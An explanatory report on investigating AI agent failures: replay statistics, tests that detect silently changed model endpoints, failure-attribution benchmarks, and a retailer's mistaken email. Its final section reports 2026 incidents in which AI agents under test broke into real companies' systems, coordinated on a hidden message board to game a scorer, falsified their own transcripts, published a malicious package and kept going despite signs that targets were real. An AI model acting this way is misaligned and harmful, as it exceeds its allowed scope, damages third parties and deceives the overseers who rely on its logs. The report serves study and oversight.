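The order of addition in turn depends on the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) credits the company Thinking Machines Lab with showing in September 2025 that changing batch sizes cause most of the variation at temperature zero. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can determine which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. The number of other people using the model at 14:06 could have affected whether the retailer's agent quoted row 27 or asked the customer a question.

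*Vosti* (2026) lists sources of variation besides batching, including how a server splits long prompts and reuses earlier calculations. It concludes that the whole serving system has to behave consistently to guarantee identical results.

Engineers have shown that they can guarantee identical output, but doing so slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab wrote calculation routines whose results don't depend on batch size and got identical output in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* puts the slowdown at about 61.5%, and at about 34% after the developers of SGLang, a serving program, refined the method. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needed identical results forced its whole batch through the slower routines and cut throughput by 56%. Its alternative is to generate text at full speed, then check it and redo any part that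 fails, so that the slowdown falls mainly on requests that need the guarantee.

*CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast routines and controls the size and shape of the work they receive. In tests on three large models, it produced identical tokens with 15% to 324% more throughput than the batch-independent method.

According to *LLM-42*, companies mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification, not for serving customers. Even if the retailer's provider offered deterministic inference, an exact replay would confirm only that this prompt leads to this email. When two next words are almost equally likely, one extra word in the ticket could change which one the model picks, so the retailer would still need many runs to learn how often the agent makes this mistake.

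### How many replays does a rare fault need?

Suppose helper-7.1 puts another customer's order in the email in 2% of the runs where the database returns several customers' rows. The chance that 100 replays all go well is

0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

If a fault appears in 2% of runs, an engineer who runs 100 replays has about a 13% chance of seeing no error and wrongly ruling the fault out. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the engineer needs ln(0.05) / ln(0.98), or 149 replays when rounded up.

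It takes far more replays to compare two versions. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed for each version is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. For 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, z₂ is 0.84. To tell a 2% rate from a 4% rate:

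n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

That makes 2,280 runs for the two versions together. A larger difference, such as 2% versus 20%, takes only about 44 runs per version to detect, although the formula is rough for so few runs.

Even 2,280 runs would be cheap for the retailer. It stored the exact prompt of the third model call, so it can send that prompt to both versions without touching the database or the mail service. A program can check each reply for order numbers that belong to someone else. At 7,500 input tokens and 310 output tokens per call, the runs would use about 17 million input tokens and 0.7 million output tokens. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for two current models. At those prices, the runs would cost about $41.

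The result would apply to only one prompt. A ticket with a different list of orders could have a very different error rate, so an operator who wants to know how the upgrade affects customers in general would need to spread the runs across many tickets. Replaying from an earlier step would instead show where in the run the error arose. Anthropic also used replays on its models' 2026 break-ins.

### Testing whether an interface still serves the same model

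An investigator who replays helper-7.1 a month later assumes that the name still refers to the same system. An operator can check this with a statistical test, without access to the provider's systems. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared answers from 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a model) in summer 2024 with answers from the original weights of four of Meta's Llama models. At 11 of the endpoints, the answers followed a different distribution from those of the original weights.

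Newer tests need less data. Miao and colleagues use the fact that models asked to pick a number, letter or colour have favourites. They put five such questions to a trusted endpoint 1,000 times each and store the answers. Later they ask the endpoint under suspicion each question 50 times and compare the two sets with a chi-squared test:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

If 600 of a model's 1,000 stored answers were 7, but only 20 of 50 new ones were, χ² would be about 7.9. A gap that large would arise by chance about 0.5% of the time. The method then combines the results of the five questions into one verdict, giving extra weight to strong evidence from any single question.

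Miao and colleagues tried this on all 240 possible substitutions of one model for another among 16 current models. For the four models whose costs they examined, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Each check cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the stored answers cost less than $1 per model. For some models, though, a change of settings alone triggered an alarm.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that uses more detailed data. Some providers return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. Chauvin and his coauthors sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and looked for lasting shifts in these probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and none affected the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. The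 researchers asked some of the providers to confirm the changes. Two replied that they couldn't share details and two didn't reply, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text of the answer. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied, so that the small variations that prevent an exact replay make the model give sometimes one and sometimes the other, even at temperature zero. Even a small change in the weights tends to break the tie.

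If the two tokens were equally likely, three answers to such a prompt would all match by chance 25% of the time. With five prompts, every set of three would match only about 0.1% of the time (0.25^5). Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. The provider's public changelog explained one of them. Together AI had redirected requests that specified Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 by its exact name to a different model, Ministral-3-14B.

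These tests detect a difference but don't identify its source. New weights, different chips and an altered hidden prompt can all trigger an alarm, while rare faults may not trigger one. When Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, a test with 250 requests would have encountered the bug about twice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could evade detection by mixing replies from several models, or by recognising the test questions and sending them to the real model. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A daily test at 5% significance would raise about 18 a year on an unchanged model.

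An operator may care more about whether the answers have become worse. techtrenches.dev's *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* describes LiveNerf, a public tracker that runs the same 78 hard questions on Claude Opus 5.5 every day and uses a second model as a control. The tracker had found no change up to 23 October 2026. The next day, a post in which someone wondered whether the model had become "dumber" began to spread, and it passed 900,000 views. The tracker had no reading yet for that day. It also holds the effort setting constant, so it would have missed Anthropic's March change to Claude Code. Running a fixed set of the retailer's own tickets through its own scaffold would be a better check on its agent.

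### Did the new version cause the wrong email?

The retailer's traces show that helper-7.1 answered the ticket and that helper-7.0 had answered the previous week's. If the provider still offers both, the retailer can replay the third model call 1,140 times on each. It can then repeat the exercise with a prompt that contains only the right customer's orders. Suppose these are the error rates:

| Version | Only the right customer's orders | All 40 rows |
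|---|---|---|
| helper-7.0 | 0% | 2% |
| helper-7.1 | 0% | 4% |

The upgrade doubled the risk, but only when the tool returned other people's orders. When it returned the correct rows, neither version made a mistake in 1,140 runs, so a true error rate above about 0.26% is unlikely. The supplier's filter therefore matters much more than the version, and the retailer should have the filter repaired before arguing with the model provider.

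The replays also give a figure for this particular email. If the new version makes every mistake that the old one would have made and some additional ones, the share of its errors that are due to the upgrade is

(4% − 2%) / 4% = 50%

The retailer could replace its recorded guess of 40% confidence with this 50%. It still couldn't determine from the replays whether this email belongs to the half of failures attributable to the upgrade. If helper-7.1 had failed in 60% of the runs and helper-7.0 in 2%, the same calculation would give 97%, and few people would doubt that the upgrade had contributed.

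### When the old version is gone

If the provider has retired helper-7.0, the retailer can complete only the second row of that table. It can show that the 40 rows were necessary for the error, but not what the old version would have done with them. A neighbouring version such as helper-6.9 is a poor substitute because its differences from helper-7.0 are also unknown.

Old traffic may help if the supplier changed its filter before the provider moved the alias, because the old version would then have handled some tickets with several customers' rows. Suppose it handled 60 of them without sending a wrong email. With an error rate of 5%, the chance of that would have been only about 5% (0.95^60), so the true rate was probably lower. That would be nearly conclusive evidence that the versions differ if helper-7.1 fails on 60% of such tickets, but almost no help if it fails on 4%, because the old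 version could easily have had the same rate. If the filter changed after the alias moved, the old version never handled such tickets.

The provider may have kept the weights and could run the stored prompt. The retailer would have to trust a company with an interest in the answer, so it should ask for all the replies, not just a summary. Another host may also still offer the snapshot, although its serving system could behave differently. For example, in August 2025, Anthropic's routing bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service, but 16% at its peak on Anthropic's own platform. If none of these options is available, the retailer should record the old version's behaviour as unknown.

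### Is it better to pin a version?

An operator can *pin* its agent to a snapshot by requesting the exact version name instead of an alias. If the retailer had done this, it would have chosen the date of the upgrade, tested helper-7.1 on its own tickets first, and known that any change in behaviour that week had a cause other than a model upgrade.

Pinning also delays fixes. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, ChatGPT's users got the earlier version back without doing anything. An operator who had pinned an agent to a similarly faulty snapshot would keep running it until someone changed the setting. If a new version resists prompt injection better, a pinned agent also goes without that improvement, which is a serious drawback for an agent that reads strangers' attachments.

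Pinning is also incomplete protection because it fixes the weights but not the serving system, so it would not have helped against the bugs of August 2025. Together AI's customers had asked for a specific model and received another. Pinning also works only while the provider offers the snapshot. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers after an export directive from the US Commerce Department. According to techtrenches.dev, customers who reached the models through Amazon's cloud lost them too, and Fable 5 returned to GitHub's coding assistant 19 days later. During that time, an operator investigating an 11 June incident that involved either model could not have replayed it.

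techtrenches.dev recommends keeping a second model family ready that has already passed the operator's tests. That keeps the service running, but a replay on another family's model reveals nothing about the one that failed. An operator that uses an open-weight model can keep its own copy of the weights, and should keep the serving software with it.

Pinning is the better choice for the retailer, provided somebody reads the release notes and can switch versions within a day. Its agent sends emails without approval, so an unannounced change could do harm before anyone notices. The $41 test costs little compared with one disclosure. The retailer should run the same stored tickets on both versions while the provider still offers them, including several tickets with unusually long database results. It should keep all the replies, because once the old snapshot is retired, perhaps only the provider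 will be able to produce more.

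## How reliably can the step that caused a failure be identified?

Even with every record on its list, and so a complete transcript of the run, the retailer would still need someone to read it and decide where the run went wrong. That is manageable for seven steps, but a coding or research agent can take hundreds, and several research groups have tested whether a language model can find the error instead. Models identify the responsible component about half the time and the exact step much less often. People often disagree about the step too.

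### What makes a step decisive

A run can contain many mistakes that make no difference to the result. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, separate out the ones that matter by asking what would have happened without them. They take a failed run, replace one mistaken action with a correct one and keep everything before it. If the run would then have succeeded, the error was decisive. Several errors can pass this test, so they choose the earliest. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and r(t) is run r with the action at step t corrected, the *decisive step* is

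t* = min { t : Z(r) = 1 and Z(r(t)) = 0 }

A transcript records the run that failed, but not what would have happened if a given step had been corrected. Anyone who names the decisive step from a transcript alone is therefore predicting how the corrected run would have ended, which depends on the later steps. Zhang, Yin and colleagues assume that the later actions would have been correct too. But a real agent might get the right data at step 4 and still make a mistake at step 6. Their assumption ignores such later mistakes, so it favours naming early steps as decisive.

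*DeFA* (2026), which presents a method for finding the decisive step in a failure, gives an example in which several agents work on a question about films. One agent finds a table of rankings at step 12. Another compares two of the rankings at step 16, and the count based on that comparison appears at step 19. The human label for the decisive step is step 16. Correcting the count at step 19 would also have produced the right answer, and step 19 is excluded only because the rule is to choose the earliest such step.

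Some papers, such as *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), look instead for the step at which failure becomes unrecoverable. Many failures have no such step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, checked 596 failed runs in which a small model served simulated airline and shop customers. An action made the goal unreachable in only 66 of them (11.1%). In the others, the agent stopped early or handed the customer to a human when it could still have finished the task. The share of failed runs with such an action depends heavily on the agent and the task, and was 87.4% for a stronger model doing telecom support.

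### Applying the definition to the wrong email

If the model's query at step 4 was too broad, a correct query would have returned only the right customer's orders, and the email would have been very unlikely to include anyone else's. A correct email at step 6 would also have prevented the disclosure, even with all 40 rows in the prompt. Both steps pass the test, so the definition selects the earlier one, the query.

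If instead the supplier's filter had changed and the model's query was right, the model's first mistake was the email. A definition limited to the agent's own actions therefore selects step 6, even though the filter had returned the wrong rows. The investigator can avoid this by also treating tool results as steps that can be corrected.

| Question | Query was too broad | Filter had changed |
|---|---|---|
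| Which is the earliest agent action whose correction prevents the wrong email? | Step 4, the query | Step 6, the email |
| Which is the earliest step if tool results count? | Step 4, the query | Step 5, the 40 rows |
| Which is the earliest agent action whose correction also keeps the orders from the model provider? | Step 4, the query | None, because the query was already right |
| After which step can nobody prevent the disclosure to the customer? | Step 7 | Step 7 |

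Correcting the email can't prevent the orders from reaching the model provider, because the scaffold sends the 40 rows there before the model starts writing the email. An investigator therefore has to define the failure before identifying the step that caused it.

### Naming the component and naming the step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested their definition on Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. A program assembled a different team for each of 126 runs, and one carefully designed team produced the other 58. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain and discussed those until they agreed.

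With GPT-4o, the best method for identifying the agent that caused the failure was right in 53.5% of cases, and a different method was best for identifying the step, at 14.2%. Both figures are averages over four settings. Random guessing would have found the step 11.6% of the time. Identifying the agent is easier because one agent may act many times in a run, so an answer can name the right agent but the wrong step.

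*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find all the errors in a run instead of one decisive error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on 148 human-annotated traces. Naagarajan and Streif found more than one marked error in 81% of the 143 TRAIL traces they examined, with an average of four per trace, so labeling one step per run often means choosing among several.

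Scores on Who&When have since risen considerably. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran five existing methods on it with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the best found the exact step in 36.4% of cases. But the runs in Who&When are fairly short, averaging 22 steps. Zhang, Feng and colleagues also collected 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, from five sources, including coding, travel planning and web browsing. On these, the same five methods found the exact step in only 2.8% to 13.2% of cases.

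The paper's own method did better. It summarises sections of the transcript, uses the summaries to pick suspicious steps, and compares the original text of those steps with the instructions the agent had received.

| Test | Model | Component correct | Exact step correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | GPT-4o, best method for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| All 1,140 long runs, new method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.1% | 24.1% |
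| 200 of the long runs, new method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 27.0% |
| The same 200 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.5% | 30.0% |
| The same 200 | Kimi K3 | 61.5% | 31.5% |

Switching to a stronger model improved the step score by only three to five points on the same 200 runs. The component scores are also less impressive than they look, because a rule that always named the role most often responsible in each source would have been right 40.3% of the time on the full set.

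Simple rules can do even better on other benchmarks. On three groups of the customer-service runs that Naagarajan and Streif studied, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. When an agent had given up, the labelling convention marked the point of giving up as the decisive step, and that point is usually the end of the run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found a similar flaw in runs where researchers had inserted errors. The agent wrote no reasoning after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can work out why a run failed.

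### Do people agree on the step?

The long runs also give a good measure of how often people disagree. Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science labelled them, and more than one student labelled 294 of the runs. Two students labelling the same run named the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of the comparisons, the steps they named were more than 20 apart. Two experts then reviewed the disagreements, and the researchers dropped 60 of 1,200 runs, some because nobody could resolve the ambiguity.

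Experienced engineers disagree too. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists judged every step in 289 failed runs and could mark as many steps as they liked. Of the steps marked by at least one specialist, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. One reason is that people differ on which strategy the agent should follow. If an agent writes code to answer a question, an engineer who thinks it should have searched the web first will mark a step that a colleague considers sensible.

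In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks underestimate models because they accept only one label per failure and count other reasonable answers as wrong. The researchers instead asked models to rank suspicious steps, then scored how well each ranking matched experts' votes on a scale from 0 to 1. On the longer runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking.

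They are partly right, because finding the labelled step in 30% of long runs seems less poor when two trained students agree only 40% of the time. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the models were scored against reviewed labels and the students against each other. But ranking steps is easier than identifying a single one, and an engineer given a sensible ranking may still have five steps to check.

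Agreement between models doesn't establish which step caused a failure. In *ReCast* (2026), three models labelled 1,496 failed runs. All three named the same step in 766 runs, about half, and two of the three agreed in another 346. People chose the step in the remaining 384. The models may have shared a bias toward certain steps, so a majority vote among them is not independent confirmation.

### Reading, searching and checking rules

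The simplest method gives a model the whole transcript and asks which agent caused the failure and at which step. It needs only the transcript and used about 17,000 tokens on the runs of the carefully designed team in Who&When, compared with 88,000 for a method that goes through the steps one at a time. Of the methods tested in 2025, it was the most accurate at naming the agent but the least accurate at naming the step, with an average step accuracy of 8.7%, below random guessing. Zhang, Yin and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty models have in finding one detail in a long text. *VERSE* (2026) reports a related pattern in coding agents, where reading a trace reveals the kind of failure far more reliably than the step.

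*Stepwise search* shows the model less of the transcript at once. In one version, the model reads the steps in order and stops at the first mistake it finds. In another, it decides which half of the transcript contains the mistake and keeps halving until one step remains. Reading in order gave the best step score in 2025, but the model can stop at an error that the agent later repairs. It also judges early steps before reading how the run ended. On the 200 long runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found 13.0% of the failure-causing steps by reading in order and 17.0% by reading everything at once.

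Both methods get worse as runs get longer. On the longest runs in Who&When, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at naming the step fell to nearly zero. Half of those runs continued for at least 48 steps after the labelled error. An error can be hard to recognise long after it happened because later work builds on it. In one of the long runs, a travel-planning agent treated nightly prices as the total for two nights. Later checks corrected a mistake in the food and activity budget but left the lodging cost wrong.

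Teams of agents add another difficulty, because one agent may correctly carry out another's faulty instruction. Zhang, Feng and colleagues assign the error to the step that gave the instruction, unless the agent receiving it introduced a new error. An investigator can apply this rule only if the transcript includes the messages between agents. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reports that *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, found that fuller traces improve attribution.

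A third method checks each step against stated rules. The retailer's check, for example, requires every returned order to belong to the customer on the ticket, so a short program can flag step 5 immediately, however long the transcript is. Somebody must write the right rule in advance, and the method can't catch a mistake that no rule covers. A very general rule is a poor substitute for a specific one. When Naagarajan and Streif looked for tool calls that had returned an error, the check separated failed runs from successful ones only moderately well, and 73 of the failures contained no such error. A broken rule may also have nothing to do with the failure, so flagged steps still need testing.

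### Replaying the run with one step altered

Replay directly tests the definition's prediction that correcting the step would change the outcome. In *CausalFlow* (2026), for example, a program replaces one step with a corrected version, keeps the earlier steps and reruns the later ones. If the outcome changes, the step counts as a cause of the failure.

Canale and Soulis used replay to score other models' diagnoses. They built a simulated online retailer in which agents handle late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. They selected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, and gave each to 13 models, which were told that it had failed. For each run, a model had to name one step and one action to replace it. A program restored the simulated company to its state before that step and carried out the new action, and the original agent then continued from there on its own, five times.

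An agent may also succeed on a second attempt without any help. The program therefore repeated the test with the agent's original action, as a placebo:

repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The best model, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points, and five of the failures were not diagnosed by any model. With so few runs, none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant.

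In one 44-step run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and after each rewrite the agent succeeded in at least four of five attempts. Two other models instead had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it succeeded in three of five. Gemini 3.8 Flash made a plausible change to a refund at step 42, but the agent then failed all five attempts, compared with three successes in five with its original action.

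Besides the transcript, an investigator replaying a run needs the files, databases and tools as they were, and the same version of the model, which the provider may have retired. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) exactly reproduced 70 of 94 runs by coding agents. Most of the other replays failed because commands had printed values that change each time, such as random tokens. The retailer would also need stand-ins for the customer database and the mail service, or the replays would send real emails.

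Rare errors are also hard to trace by replay. Canale and Soulis kept only failures in which the unaltered replay succeeded at most 20% of the time, which would have excluded the wrong email. In the error rates invented earlier for that example, the new model version sends other customers' data in only 4% of runs with all 40 rows, so an unaltered replay of the third model call succeeds 96% of the time. Replacing the 40 rows with the right customer's orders raises this to about 100%. An investigator who corrected the rows, replayed once and saw a good email would have learned almost nothing. Showing that the rows mattered would take hundreds of replays, as in the comparison of model versions.

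For the retailer's short run, it would be sensible to check the run against the rules first, then have a model suggest other suspicious steps, and finally test all of these steps by replay. A company with runs of several hundred steps can do the same, but it should expect the model's first suggestion to be wrong more often than right.

### The step to blame and the best place for a fix

*DCFA* (2026), which presents another attribution method, argues that the decisive error is the most actionable point for repairing a failure. This is often true, but an early mistake may be hard to prevent when a later one is easy to block. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a customer-support agent that reads a hidden instruction, decides to issue a refund and then issues it. The paper says it is wrong to blame the refund call, which only carried out a decision made one step earlier. This is convincing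 as a judgement about blame, but a limit on the refund tool would still have stopped the loss, and it would also stop bad refunds with other causes.

Canale and Soulis found that models that often agreed with the others on which step caused a failure were not always good at repairing the run. GPT-6 Astra picked the step that the other models chose most often in 87% of runs, the highest rate of the 13 models, but it ranked eighth by repair.

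They also tested supervision of runs in progress. A second model, which did not know whether the run would fail, saw each irreversible action before the agent carried it out and could replace one action per run. Gemini 3.8 Flash raised the success rate on failing runs by 45.5 points and intervened in only two of 25 runs that were going well. GPT-6.1 Sol raised it by 30.6 points, compared with 45.2 when it diagnosed the same runs afterwards. It tended to use its one replacement early to make the agent read something, and the agent could then repeat its mistake later. The results suggest that a check close to the harmful action can work well even when the original error came much earlier, but they come from one simulated company, and a single model produced 41 of the 62 failures.

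Sending the wrong email is the last irreversible action in that incident, so a check before step 7 would protect the customer whose history it contained. A check between steps 5 and 6 would be better, because it would also keep the other customers' orders from the model provider. That check could apply the same rule, that every row must belong to the customer on the ticket. The narrower database credential proposed earlier would be better still, since the other customers' rows would never leave the database.

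The retailer still needs to know where the error began. If the supplier's filter was at fault, the supplier has to repair it for its other clients as well, and may have to pay for the breach. The retailer could find out whether the filter was at fault by comparing the model's request with the database's own log, without deciding which of the agent's seven steps was decisive.

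## What did the investigations of 2026 show?

Comparing records held by different companies also solved a much larger case than that of the wrong email. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Neither company knew that those agents were responsible until 20 July. After OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, Anthropic searched its own test records and found that its models had also broken into outside systems. The investigators used security alerts, platform logs, transcripts and replays, which sometimes supported different conclusions about the same event.

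### What Hugging Face could establish alone

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the company noticed the intrusion when several security signals, sorted by a language model, fitted together. The agents had taken credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that responses had been slower at weekends.

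*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later technical timeline. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or about 160 an hour for four and a half days, from the agents' logs on a code sandbox (an isolated environment for running code). They grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, which left roughly a third as many items to examine. A log of this kind mainly shows what an attacker tried, so investigators have to match it with the platform's own records to establish which attempts worked.

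Hugging Face used AI to analyse the log and says this took hours instead of days. It first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from reaching another company.

Hugging Face could not tell from the log which model had carried out the attack. It suggested either a hosted model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safety rules or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong; according to OpenAI, most of the activity came from an unreleased research model and some from GPT-5.6 Sol, both running with reduced safeguards for a test.

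### What OpenAI had already noticed

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August shows that the company had noticed unusual behaviour well before the agents reached Hugging Face, some of it in earlier training and test runs.

| Date | Signal | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission | None reported |
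| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a program probing the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the agents' message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared internal service | Responders found that the service had been compromised and rebuilt it; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
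| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems | Responders stopped the ExploitGym runs and investigated |

Responders found the message board on 27 June, so OpenAI had useful evidence two weeks before the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI writes, however, that the leaders of incident response did not know about the board in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several such signs.

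The alert on 19 July came about eight days after that first extraction and concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. If those agents had been more cautious, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its role.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for the credentials to be revoked and heard that they already had been. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Two unrelated attackers would be very unlikely to share the credentials, the server and the account, though they could have obtained the same leaked credential.

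OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. This is plausible, but it is easier to detect an incident after studying it. Also, the people who received the 27 June alert investigated it correctly but then let the run continue. To address this, OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

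### What the transcripts added

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

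OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. METR found that the agents recognised the attack was outside their task but joined because they expected it to help the group find ways to cheat.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This comparison is strong evidence that impossible tasks contributed, although it was not an experiment. Agents with hard tasks also tended to work longer, which gave them more time to find the board.

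The transcripts also changed the explanation of the likely motive. Hugging Face's investigators concluded, in the passage Schneier quotes, that the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions, but METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the secret text the test asked for, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI had never set up such a check. OpenAI's report still describes the aim as finding solutions, but METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because agents that could already produce the answer had little reason to steal it.

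Only the agents' messages and written reasoning could show this, but the same agents had learned to falsify parts of their transcripts. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, that an agent had appeared to run one command while running another. In one case, the recorded command should have returned "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small tests. Its automatic search missed some known examples, so the true share is probably higher.

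OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two accounts may be compatible if OpenAI means that no agent changed an entry after the system stored it. METR also found no successful change of that kind. But a log can still mislead an investigator if it accurately stores a false result. An investigator who suspects this needs a record made outside the agent's reach, such as Hugging Face's own logs.

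METR's investigation had other limits. Its staff relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their datasets lacked a small part of the activity. They also couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had stopped all use of it on 25 July and moved its weights to restricted storage. This was sensible containment, but it prevented METR from using replays to test what had caused the model's behaviour.

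OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The only evidence on that question is OpenAI's own review. It found that during one of the training runs that produced the model, the model increasingly often probed its surroundings beyond what its tasks allowed. Training rewarded some of those attempts, which would have reinforced the habit.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

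Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. In each incident, a model had to find a piece of secret text by breaking into an invented company's computers. The model was told in its prompt that there was no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had left the connection open.

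- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with the invented one. It did so in four separate runs.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **An unreleased research model** lost contact with its intended target and broke into another company's systems instead. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

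Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of them by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI's automatic security system had removed the package in under an hour, but the removal did not lead anyone to Anthropic.

The July search missed the fourth incident because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR. The incident happened in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable. The model tried to abandon the task, but another configuration mistake prevented this. The model then entered a third party's system and read one person's private information.

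The wider search of about 481 million transcripts had two stages. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as severe.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but weak check on the method. A scan that detects half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time (0.5^4), and one that detects 70% would do so about 24% of the time. The scan could therefore have missed a good share of similar cases. It also looked for severe incidents, and Anthropic discovered the false tip to the Philadelphia police only later.

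### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. This was reasonable on the evidence it had. The prompt had given the models false information about the internet, and they often wrote that the systems they found were part of a simulation. The research model had also stopped once it recognised a real target, which Anthropic saw as a reason for cautious optimism.

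By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' behaviour was a serious part of the problem. It identified *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps pursuing a task that could cause harm. It also wrote that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

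Anthropic took the Mythos 5 transcript and showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the original run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly said so in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

Those two figures overstate the difference somewhat. The copies answered a direct question about whether a result looked real, whereas the original raised the matter only on its own initiative. The copies also hadn't seen the prompt's false claim that there was no internet access. Even so, a person who needed a phone number to publish the package, and had to look for money to pay for it, would probably have questioned that claim.

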